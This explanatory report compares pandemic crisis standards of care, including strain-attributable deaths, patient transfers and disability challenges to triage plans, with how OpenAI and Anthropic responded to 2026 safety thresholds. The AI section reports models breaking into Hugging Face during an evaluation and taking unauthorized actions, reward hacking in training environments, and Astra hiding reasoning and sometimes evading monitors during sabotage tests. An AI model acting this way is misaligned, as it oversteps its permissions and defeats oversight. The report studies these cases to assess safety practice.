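Doubling the odds of death less than doubles the risk. If 15% of patients would die in uncrowded hospitals, an odds ratio of 2.00 implies that about 26% would die in the most crowded ones.

Kadri and colleagues estimated that 5,868 deaths, or 23.2% of the total, were potentially attributable to the strain on hospitals, with a plausible range of 3,584 to 8,171. The link between strain and deaths appeared on ordinary wards, in intensive care and among patients on ventilators. It was stronger in the summer than in the spring, although doctors had better treatments by then.

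A later study of 223,380 patients at 620 hospitals produced a similar estimate for the second half of 2021. It attributed about 7,375 deaths, or one in five, to strain, according to ACP Hospitalist's *One in five COVID-19 deaths during delta wave …* (2024). The link between strain and deaths was about the same in small hospitals with a single intensive care unit as in large ones with the most advanced equipment.

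Neither study shows what effect declared triage would have had. To find out, researchers would have to compare equally crowded hospitals that did and did not follow a protocol, but almost no hospital followed one. The studies also cannot separate deaths caused by withheld treatment from those caused by overstretched staff. Patients at crowded hospitals may have been sicker in ways the records missed, and Kadri and colleagues list this kind of confounding as a limitation.

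Another reason not to treat the 5,868 deaths as the number a protocol could have prevented is that a protocol cannot supply missing nurses and machines. If four patients need dialysis and a hospital can treat only two, two will go without under any rule. A good protocol might reduce deaths somewhat by directing treatment to the patients it is most likely to save.

### Moving patients before ranking them

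Load-balancing means moving patients, staff or equipment between hospitals so that none has to ration. It can give an overwhelmed hospital more capacity, whereas a triage protocol can only rank the patients. If 100 patients moved from one of the most crowded hospitals to one with a surge index between the 75th and 90th percentiles, expected deaths among them would fall from about 26 to 18, using the same 15% baseline. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because this estimate assumes that crowding causes the whole difference in survival, that the journey harms nobody and that the new arrivals do not overwhelm the second hospital.

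Many planners came to see ensuring access to care and quickly relieving local shortages as their first duty, and ASPR TRACIE wants crisis planning to shift from triage to these tasks. Hick and colleagues advise hospitals to prolong contingency care for as long as they can, and expect staff will rarely need to take life support from one patient to give it to another. They would keep a triage team for those cases and for when patients compete directly for a life-saving resource. For other unusual decisions, they want bedside doctors to have written guidance or a colleague to consult.

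Hospitals did not always cooperate. According to *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19*, some refused transfers because of a patient's insurance status. Mukherjee said in *Experts Revisit Processes Surrounding Crisis Standards of Care* (2021) that New York City hospital systems moved patients within their own networks but rarely to other networks. In Idaho, a clinician who wanted to bring in a rural patient for dialysis, even to a hallway bed, waited two hours before the transfer center's supervisor refused.

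Wynia rejects the conclusion that triage plans were unnecessary, because they were meant to prevent undeclared rationing. He defended the idea of crisis standards to The Colorado Sun and blamed a failure to carry it out. He wants a team that can see the whole hospital, and preferably the whole state, to decide who gets a bed, because a doctor working alone may let someone die for lack of a bed when one is free at a hospital six miles away.

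The disagreement is smaller than it seems. Wynia counts load-balancing as part of crisis standards, and he co-wrote both papers that urge planners to give it more weight. But he was probably too harsh on Arizona when he said the state had not required hospitals to balance their loads. The governor had ordered them to join the Surge Line.

His argument is strongest where transfers are no longer possible. Statewide call centers often found a bed for a patient, but when every hospital was full, often no policy or authority could make one accept a transfer. New Mexico had roughly reached that point by October 2021. When every emergency department in Anchorage was full, the hospitals took turns accepting the next patient, which shared the burden but added no intensive care beds. Someone then has to choose, and having a rule ready is better than leaving the choice to whoever answers the phone.

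That rule would also have to cover patients who were not yet in the hospital. An Idaho intensive care doctor described choosing between a very sick patient at the hospital and a less sick one four hours away, with no scoring system that could compare them. The distant patient was in greater danger because the small hospital there could do so little.

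## What AI companies did when thresholds were reached

The closest AI equivalent of a state declaring crisis standards came in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that a new model, Astra, might have reached the highest level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, delayed the release and added safeguards, then released the model 27 days after announcing the finding. It is hard to tell how much the framework caused this response, because other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems only weeks earlier, which alone gave OpenAI good reason to slow down.

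### Astra from first finding to release

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had never placed a model at this level.

On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before, based on several days of tests and expert opinion, that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. Automated monitors would read Astra's written reasoning whenever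 it worked as an agent, so staff could interrupt risky activity. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A significant number of Astra workloads were also waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems, with priority given to safety and alignment research. Some Astra training and testing already met the new requirements. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

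OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it did not in itself delay the version that customers received.

### How firm the finding was

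Strong evidence supported the Critical finding, but some evidence did not. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to attack widely used, hardened software and supervised it without giving it any ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model defeated a web browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defenses. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

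Irregular, an outside security company, got a less clear result. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's test of attacks on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges.

These results may be compatible. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet, probably on different targets. Still, the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described successful attacks on only two in its expert tests. OpenAI could have made a respectable case from this evidence that it had not reached the threshold. Karnofsky had described enormous pressure at Anthropic to make that kind of case, so OpenAI deserves credit for not making it.

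By September 1, however, OpenAI had less to lose by declaring Astra Critical, because it announced in the same post that the safeguards were good enough for release. The company had risked more with its August 7 statement, when it admitted to a possible danger before it had finished preparing for it.

### What the framework required

OpenAI set itself several requirements in version 2 of its framework (April 2025), including a halt in development. The table compares these requirements with what the company reported doing.

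| What OpenAI wrote in 2025 | What it did in 2026 | Did it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards if a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding | Announced stricter controls on August 7, more than three weeks before the formal finding | Yes |
| At Critical, "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard" | Paused Astra work that did not meet the new controls and held back some training, but let other work continue | Depends on when the duty began |
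| At Critical, have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, whatever the plans for release | Isolated its systems, encrypted saved copies of Astra and monitored all of the model's work with tools | Yes, in its own judgment |
| Have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before deployment | Judged them sufficient on September 1 and released Astra on September 3 | Yes, in its own judgment |
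| Have the Safety Advisory Group make a recommendation and leadership decide | Followed this procedure for the public launch | Yes |
| "Expect to further update" the framework before any model reaches Critical | Was still planning to revise it on August 18, and applied the 2025 definition on September 1 | Apparently not |

The halt is the hardest requirement to judge. OpenAI stopped only some of the model's training, while Fortune described the requirement as a commitment to pause development once a model reached the threshold, which many readers would take to mean stopping all of its training.

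OpenAI can reasonably argue that its policy, read literally, never required it to halt. The halt applies to a model that reaches the Critical level, and on August 7 OpenAI had found only that it could not rule this out. When it made the formal finding on September 1, it already had its new safeguards. But on that reading, a company can always avoid a halt by delaying the finding until its safeguards are ready. Anthropic's policy in 2025 left less room for this, because doubt alone was enough to require the ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI wrote that models "forecasted to reach" Critical need extra protection during development, but it did not require a halt on the basis of a forecast.

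Any required halt might also have been short, because it would last only until OpenAI had "specified" the necessary standards. OpenAI could in principle do that by writing them down, though it would then have to meet the separate requirement for adequate safeguards during development. The 2025 framework lists example safeguards for the High level in an appendix but leaves the Critical standard for later, so OpenAI had to work out what Astra needed while preparing to release it. The expected update would have been the natural place to set that standard beforehand. The word "expect" is more a prediction than a promise, but OpenAI's failure to update the framework in time made the halt much harder for outsiders to check.

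Outsiders also cannot easily check whether safeguards are "sufficient". OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave no pass mark with these figures, although its framework calls for one for each safeguard. The marks may be in the internal safeguards report, which OpenAI published only in summary. Without them, readers can see that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol but not whether a score of 85% would have blocked its release.

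### The threshold or the break-in

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Redwood Research, an outside group OpenAI asked to look into the incident, thought the models were trying to get a high score and were not pursuing a longer-term scheme.

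OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down, but its emphasis changed. In early August it first told Axios that it was pausing some work because of what Astra might be able to do, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On August 18 it named both causes in writing, but told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On September 1 it wrote in a post that it had paused certain training for two weeks "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to make its training systems more secure.

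The last account fits the dates best. OpenAI reached its finding about Astra on the night of August 6, and on August 18 it wrote about the two-week pause as something it had already done. If the pause lasted a full two weeks and was over by August 18, it began by August 4, before the finding. This is only an inference, because OpenAI did not give a start date in these posts and "two weeks" may be approximate. But it fits the order of events in the system card, where OpenAI wrote that it introduced strict controls after the break-in and "soon after" determined that Astra might be Critical.

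Most of the other measures are easier to attribute to a single cause. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the workloads one by one. Because of the finding about Astra, OpenAI added stricter requirements for that model. It extended monitoring from training and testing to everything Astra did with tools, and paused Astra work that fell short of the new security standard. The hold on the largest run probably had both causes, since OpenAI wanted more evidence about its models' behavior as well as safer systems to train them in.

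The break-in would therefore probably have led to the two-week pause even if OpenAI had never written a framework. It may also have sped up the later response to Astra, because by August 7 engineers had been tightening security for some time and had begun building some of what a Critical model would need. If Astra had reached the threshold without the earlier break-in, OpenAI might have had to choose between halting for longer and interpreting its own rule more loosely.

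The framework required little of OpenAI after an event like the break-in. The company has promised to review whether its safeguards are sufficient if it finds evidence that they are not working as expected, but it has not promised to pause. After testing the safeguards on its public products, OpenAI believed they would have prevented the break-in, which suggests that the weakness was in how it ran models internally. The Midas Project had complained about inadequate internal safeguards five months earlier, in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

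### What it cost and what it bought

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave few figures. It estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, with large differences between workloads. The share of OpenAI's total computing was lower, because the company does not monitor everything in this way. It later applied similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools. OpenAI also spent the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on an older Nvidia chip on one part of its automated search for jailbreaks.

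The length of the delay is unknown. Axios reported in August that Astra's release date was unclear, so there is no original date to compare with the September 3 release. The delay could have been a few days or most of the 27 days between the first announcement and the release.

The monitoring system has its own if-then rule. When a monitor detects a likely violation of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This resembles the scripted triggers that the Institute of Medicine recommended for frontline hospital staff, because the teams can act without first agreeing on how dangerous the model is. The rule is also stricter than the one for halting development of a model like Astra, because unresolved doubt leads to a pause.

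Some of the results were encouraging. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in, and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI added on September 9 that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and that models may recognize when they are being evaluated.

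A more serious weakness is that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release. The model had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to perform certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI regards the model's own good behavior as its main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. That approach is defensible, but it means the judgment that the safeguards were sufficient depends heavily on tests of Astra's behavior, which a model might recognize as tests.

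### Anthropic's restrictions and pauses

In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability too dangerous for general release and offered the model only to selected organizations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. In late May, the company reported "swift progress" on safeguards and planned to release models of similar ability widely within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026).

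That release came in June in two versions. Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that could block questions about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the company said this happened in under 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5 went to selected partners, the US government and approved biology researchers.

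In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview after finding a dangerous ability, then widened access once it had better safeguards. This looks much like a capability threshold at work, but Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause two months earlier, in February, so that commitment cannot explain the restriction. The company decided for itself that the model was too dangerous, and later that its new safeguards were good enough.

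Anthropic also paused parts of its training in 2026 because of problems it had found. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which the company published on August 31, 2026, describes a freeze of about a month that spring on changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules from which a model learns. Anthropic had been producing environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it found faults in more than 10% of those in use, including some that let a model earn rewards by cheating.

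A further pause began after it came to light in July and August that Claude models had taken unauthorized actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier reinforcement learning environments for those models. By the end of August most of this training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for staff to review them or for an improved monitor.

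Anthropic had given a different impression earlier that month. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's pause was probably still under way then, or had only recently ended. The company may have thought its pause too limited to be comparable. Even so, outsiders did not learn of the pause until Anthropic chose to tell them, and this would have been true even if the company had ended it too early.

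### The six-week delay

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay that did not follow an incident. News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported for CNN that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also referred to the release in the headline, but reported in the article that the company had pushed back training by at least six weeks.

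The more detailed reports support the second version. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) says that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) says the date moved from November to January. Lotz also lists pausing model launches among the voluntary practices that Amodei described, which may be the source of the other version. Starting training later would normally delay the release too.

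A company that holds back a finished model can test it first and cite the results. Anthropic's next model did not exist yet, so the company could not have been responding to a measured capability. It could have acted on a forecast, but Lotz reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said its two main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei also said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

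In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the company's measures as "voluntary and unilateral" first steps that it hoped "to formalize over time". He still considered it infeasible and undesirable to stop or pause AI development as a whole. According to Lotz, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

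Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and Nolan reports that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may instead have been responding to rumors over the weekend about a breakthrough in breaking encryption. Still, the rise suggests that companies may overestimate how much a short delay hurts them, at least when they can present it as responsible leadership. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, which is probably a better sign of how seriously it took the delay.

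### Kept commitments and discretionary pauses

A company makes a discretionary pause when it slows down without having promised to. One way to tell this from a kept commitment is to ask whether the company would have broken its word by carrying on as before.

| Episode in 2026 | What prompted it | Did an earlier promise require it? | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Mainly the Hugging Face break-in | Apparently not, though OpenAI had promised to review failing safeguards | OpenAI satisfied with its security and monitoring |
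| OpenAI's extra safeguards for Astra and delayed release | Possible Critical capability | Largely yes | OpenAI's finding that the safeguards were sufficient |
| Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview | The model's hacking ability | Not the pause commitment, which Anthropic had dropped | Stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic's summer training pause | Unauthorized actions by Claude models | Anthropic cited none | New monitoring and, for some environments, manual review |
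| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | A wish to improve security and alignment | No, Amodei called it voluntary | Satisfactory progress, in January at the earliest |

Only the measures specific to Astra come close to a kept commitment. If OpenAI had released the model without stronger safeguards after finding that it was Critical, critics could have quoted the framework against the company. Anthropic could have begun pretraining in November as planned without breaking a promise.

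A discretionary pause can be just as strong and useful. Anthropic's delay may last longer than OpenAI's, and it comes before the risky work starts. But neither the public nor rival companies can count on the next one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, welcomed the summer's pauses as a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

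Voluntary pauses are also weak evidence of whether promises constrain companies, since a company that chooses to slow down did not need a promise to do so. Even Astra is a poor test, because the break-in had already given OpenAI strong reasons to improve its security. A better test would be a model that crosses a threshold when nothing has recently gone wrong and a competitor is about to release a better one.

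In November, Anthropic announced a measure that is closer to a rule. Each time it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. The measure has a condition, an action and a fixed length, so anyone who can see inside the company should be able to tell easily whether it waited. But Anthropic calls the measure an experiment, and someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier. Amodei wants lawmakers to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models.

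## Disability and the criteria for who receives care

Almost no hospital ranked patients by a written protocol during the pandemic, but the criteria in those protocols led to a long legal dispute. Disability groups complained to the federal government that state plans would let hospitals refuse ventilators to people because of their disabilities, and several states rewrote their plans in response. One of the first complaints was about Alabama's plan.

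### What the state plans said

In its 2010 criteria for rationing ventilators in a mass respiratory emergency, Alabama told hospitals to "not offer mechanical ventilator support" to people with particular intellectual or cognitive disabilities, according to *Alabama withdraws discriminatory ventilator rationing policy* (2020) by the Center for Public Representation, a disability rights group that helped bring the complaint. The grounds for refusal allegedly included "profound mental retardation" and "moderate to severe dementia", according to the federal health department's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020).

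An appendix to the criteria contradicted itself. *Discrimination and Bias in State Triage Protocols Toward Populations With Intellectual Disabilities* (Felt, Mitcham and colleagues, 2021) quotes a passage stating that people with severe intellectual disability may be "poor candidates for ventilator support", but also that people with significant neurological impairments can live happy, productive lives. The passage also tells staff to assess how the patient functioned before the illness, including socially, intellectually and professionally, although a patient's career has no bearing on whether a ventilator will get them through pneumonia.

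Alabama published new guidelines in February 2020, but the old criteria stayed on some state web pages, and it was unclear whether any of them still applied. Felt and colleagues found only general principles in the new guidelines, so a hospital that wanted step-by-step instructions might still have turned to the old criteria.

Few states singled out intellectual disability so bluntly, but many ranked patients by how long they could expect to live. In *Rationing with Respect to Age during a Pandemic*, Scire, Jeong and colleagues (2021) searched online for the plans of all 50 states and the District of Columbia between April and June 2020, and contacted officials, medical societies or local ethicists when they found nothing. They kept only the 35 plans that were final and endorsed by the state.

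| How the plan ranked patients | States |
|---|---|
| Short-term survival, up to one year | 7 |
| Survival over the next one to five years | 7 |
| Total remaining life-years | 13 |
| An age cutoff | 1 |
| General ethical principles only | 7 |

Life-years are the years a patient can expect to live after treatment. Under a plan that maximizes them, saving one patient with 40 years left counts as much as saving four patients with ten years each. Kentucky had the only age cutoff, which would have allowed hospitals to exclude everyone over 85.

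Scire and colleagues concluded that 21 of the 35 plans rationed by age or life-years, 17 as a primary consideration and four only to break ties or as a lesser factor. They put each plan in the broadest category that any part of it fitted, so the 13 plans in the life-years category may include some that used life-years only for ties. They judged each plan by its instructions because the terminology was unreliable. Nine plans used the term "life-years", and between them they applied it in four different ways.

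### Four criteria

The complaints turned on differences between criteria that some plans ran together.

| Criterion | What staff ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | Does the patient have a condition on the list? | Alabama's refusal of ventilators to people with certain intellectual disabilities |
| Quality of life | How good, or how active, is the patient's life? | The assessment of social and professional function in Alabama's appendix |
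| Long-term life expectancy | How long would the patient live after recovering? | An early Pennsylvania draft that considered illnesses affecting survival over ten years |
| Short-term survival | Is the patient likely to survive this illness? | A SOFA score |

*Who Gets the Ventilator?* (Bagenstos, 2020) reports that the University of Washington Medical Center's guidelines set the goal of "healthy, long-term survival". This goal combines length of life with quality of life, because the word "healthy" lets staff count a year with a disability for less than a year without one.

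The boundary between short-term and long-term survival is also disputed. Scire and colleagues treated survival of up to a year as short-term. In *The Treatment of Disability under Crisis Standards*, Ne'eman, Stein and colleagues (2021) counted survival beyond days or weeks after leaving the hospital as long-term. The University of Pittsburgh's 2021 policy gives extra points to patients expected to die of an end-stage condition within a year, a criterion that is short-term under the first definition and long-term under the second. A state that promises to consider only "short-term survival" therefore commits to little unless it specifies the length of time.

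### The complaints and what states changed

The Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program and The Arc, a national disability organization, filed their complaint on March 24, 2020, with the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Alabama had to comply with federal anti-discrimination law because it received HHS funds. Fifteen days after the complaint, the office announced a settlement in which Alabama agreed to take down the 2010 criteria, state publicly that they were not in effect, and leave age cutoffs and similar disability provisions out of future plans. The office closed the case without finding the state liable.

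Pennsylvania settled a civil rights complaint with HHS's Office for Civil Rights on April 16, according to *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020). The state's draft standards followed an early version of the Pittsburgh model, which gave examples of illnesses that affect survival over ten years. Scire and colleagues report that Pennsylvania shortened the period to five years, removed the named conditions and added a statement against discrimination. At this stage, the office closed a complaint even though the state still ranked patients partly by how long they were expected to live.

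Tennessee's plan denied critical care to people with spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, if they needed help with daily activities. After a complaint to HHS's Office for Civil Rights, the state revised the plan in June 2020 so that it would not discriminate by disability or age (HHS, *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans*, 2020). *Resolution of Federal Civil Rights Complaint Raises the Bar* (2020), by the disability rights group DREDF, counts the complaint as one of nearly a dozen by the same national coalition. In January 2021 the office announced revisions by North Carolina, two regional bodies in Texas and the Indian Health Service (American Hospital Association, 2021).

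Arizona's case took longer, although the state had activated its plan. The Arizona Center for Disability Law (2020) and others complained on July 17, 2020, less than three weeks after the activation. The state settled in May 2021, after its July and January surges had passed. The settlement was stricter than Pennsylvania's. According to the Bazelon Center (2021), a legal advocacy group, Arizona hospitals could consider only short-term survival, and the new rules explicitly prohibited long-term predictions. Bloomberg Law's *Arizona Amends Virus Care Standards to Protect Disabled Patients* (2021) describes the settlement as the office's tenth over alleged disability discrimination during the pandemic.

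Arizona also required hospitals to make reasonable modifications to its version of the SOFA score for patients with disabilities. SOFA rates brain function with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which was designed for sudden brain injuries and measures how well a patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves. A man with cerebral palsy who cannot speak intelligibly may be fully alert and still score 12 out of 15, which adds two SOFA points. If he had the same pneumonia as the 50-year-old woman whose SOFA total was six, his total would be eight. Staff can correct this by scoring him against his own baseline, which removes the two points because his speech is no worse than usual.

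Many states also told hospitals not to take a personal ventilator from a patient who had brought it from home and depended on it. Rhode Island allowed a longer trial on a ventilator if a disabled patient might need more time to show improvement.

Ne'eman and colleagues compared 58 plans from 35 states to see how far the changes had spread. Seventeen states had revised their plans during the pandemic. States that made their last revision between June 2020 and January 2021 were less likely than those that had revised earlier to exclude whole categories of patients, and more likely to specify modifications to scores. Only five states were in the earlier group, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The researchers openly support the disability groups' position, but anyone can check their coding against the plans.

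The main exception was long-term survival, a criterion that Alabama, Arizona and New Mexico all added in revisions during the study period. Arizona and New Mexico were the two states that had authorized ventilator triage before late 2021, so the criterion advocates found hardest to remove was present where hospitals were most likely to use it.

Predicting survival after discharge was still common after the emergency. *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity* (Ennis, Riggan and colleagues, 2023) examined the 32 detailed state procedures that were public in June 2023. Twenty-one asked staff to estimate survival after discharge, in some cases only over six months. Montana and Oklahoma asked for ten-year predictions for cancer patients. Eleven states still had exclusion lists, but in five of them the listed conditions would cause death almost immediately. One of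 those five was Utah, which had also faced a complaint.

By then the civil rights office had advised against considering survival long after discharge. It explained in its February 2022 guidance that such survival is hard to predict and unlikely to depend on the rationed treatment. Many states had not followed this advice, which suggests that a specific complaint influenced states more than general guidance did.

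### The case for ranking by survival

Persad (2020), in *Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic*, defended ranking patients by survival. He rejected quality-of-life judgments, as the advocates did. His argument has three steps:

1. Hospitals should use scarce devices to save as many lives as possible.
2. Medical evidence can fairly predict who is likely to survive.
3. Giving a patient lower priority on that evidence is therefore not discrimination, even if a disability is what lowers their chances.

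Bagenstos, a lawyer for the complainants in several of these cases, disputed the first step. He argued that people disagree about the purpose of rationing, and that even a lottery would be fairer than placing the burden on disabled people, who have little say in writing the rules. In his view, a disability should count only if it stops the treatment from working or will kill the patient very soon even with treatment. Persad replied that saving lives is a core goal of medicine, and that rules for allocating donated organs already consider survival. He also argued that a lottery would probably save fewer patients with disabilities.

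Other advocates accept much of the first step. Ne'eman and colleagues support ranking patients by their chance of surviving to discharge, but would ignore how long they might live afterward and how much treatment they need. They concede that ignoring the amount of treatment will save fewer lives, because a ventilator that one patient needs for 20 days might have saved two patients who each needed it for ten. They defend this loss because disability law routinely requires institutions to accept some inefficiency for the sake of equality.

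*Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* estimates the effect of leaving out age, using a simulation based on 3,707 admissions for ventilator support in a New York hospital system. With one bed for every two patients, ranking by age band saved about 29 lives and 3,400 life-years per thousand patients. New York's protocol, which did not consider age, saved about 13 lives and 416 life-years. Ranking by age band therefore saved modestly more lives but far more life-years. Since 3,400 life-years is about 117 for each life saved, most of the difference in life-years must come from saving younger patients in place of older ones, which is the tradeoff that advocates for disabled and older people oppose.

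The second step, that survival can be predicted fairly, is weaker for long periods than for short ones. Persad pointed out that courts use life expectancy to set damages and that Medicare uses a six-month prognosis to decide who qualifies for hospice. He thought fixed medical criteria would leave less room for bias than unguided decisions under time pressure. But the criteria can be wrong. Many plans excluded people with cystic fibrosis whose lung function was below a certain level. Ne'eman and colleagues traced this rule to a 2004 Ontario plan, which was meant to exclude conditions that kill more than half of patients within one to two years. The evidence for the rule was a study of patients from the 1970s and 1980s, and people with cystic fibrosis now live much longer.

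A defender of triage can answer that this is a reason to update the criterion, and that scoring patients against their baseline makes SOFA more accurate as well as fairer. That is a good answer for predictions of survival to discharge, because hospitals soon learn whether they were right. It is much less convincing for predictions of survival over five or ten years. Ennis and colleagues cite studies in which doctors misjudged prognosis even within their own specialty and for patients near death. Persad himself preferred shorter-term predictions, partly because poverty and injustice affect how long people live, a problem that also arises with race.

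The third step is mainly a legal argument. In *Respecting Disability Rights*, Mello, Persad and White (2020) agreed with the advocates that discrimination law still applies in an emergency, but disagreed with them about what it prohibits. Persad argued that courts have condemned stereotypes and groundless judgments, not predictions based on evidence. He relied on *Alexander v. Choate*, a 1985 case in which the Supreme Court let Tennessee limit Medicaid coverage to 14 hospital days a year, even though the limit was harder on disabled people. Bagenstos relied on the same case because the Court also warned that an institution cannot define a benefit in a way that excludes disabled people.

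Persad added that survival-based triage would probably save more disabled people overall. Ne'eman and colleagues rejected this defense, arguing that the law protects each person, so an employer could not excuse discrimination against one disabled worker by hiring two others. They are right about individual rights, but their argument does not establish whether triage based on an accurate prediction is discrimination. The settlements also left that question open, because states changed their plans without a court ruling on it. Disability advocates and defenders of survival-based triage come closest to agreement on short-term survival, the criterion with the best evidence.

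### Germany's law and its annulment

People with severe disabilities complained to Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, that they had no protection if intensive care ran short. In 2021 the court ordered the legislature to protect them, and parliament passed a triage law in December 2022. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the law allowed doctors to consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival, and ruled out disability, age and frailty as criteria. Two doctors with intensive care experience normally had to agree on each decision.

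Unlike the Pittsburgh policy, the law also prohibited doctors from taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another. That protects disabled patients already receiving treatment but favors whoever arrives first.

Doctors then challenged the law. They included two emergency and intensive care doctors from Bremerhaven, according to the Bremen medical association's statement *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (Ärztekammer Bremen, 2025). In a decision published in November 2025, the court declared the law void because it interfered with doctors' freedom to practice their profession and because the power to pass it belonged to the German states, not the federal government. A notice in the federal law gazette, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), confirms the annulment.

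The court did not decide whether short-term survival was an acceptable criterion, and the 2021 duty to protect disabled people remained. The medical association welcomed the decision. The Deutscher Behindertenrat, which represents disability organizations, feared that protection would now depend on where a patient lives, and called the ruling a fatal signal in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025). In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners urged the states to agree immediately on uniform rules.

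### Who found the faults

Alabama's criteria were ten years old when the complaint was filed. The early American plans were written mostly by bioethicists and clinicians, and Ne'eman and colleagues found that civil rights groups had paid them little attention because other problems seemed more pressing. Legal scholars had noticed the danger, and a 2011 article, *Valuing lives*, examined which triage criteria might break disability law. But states changed little until the pandemic gave advocates a reason to read the plans closely. Advocates then wrote letters in 38 states and filed more than a dozen complaints. For this they needed both the published text and an office with the power to act on what they found.

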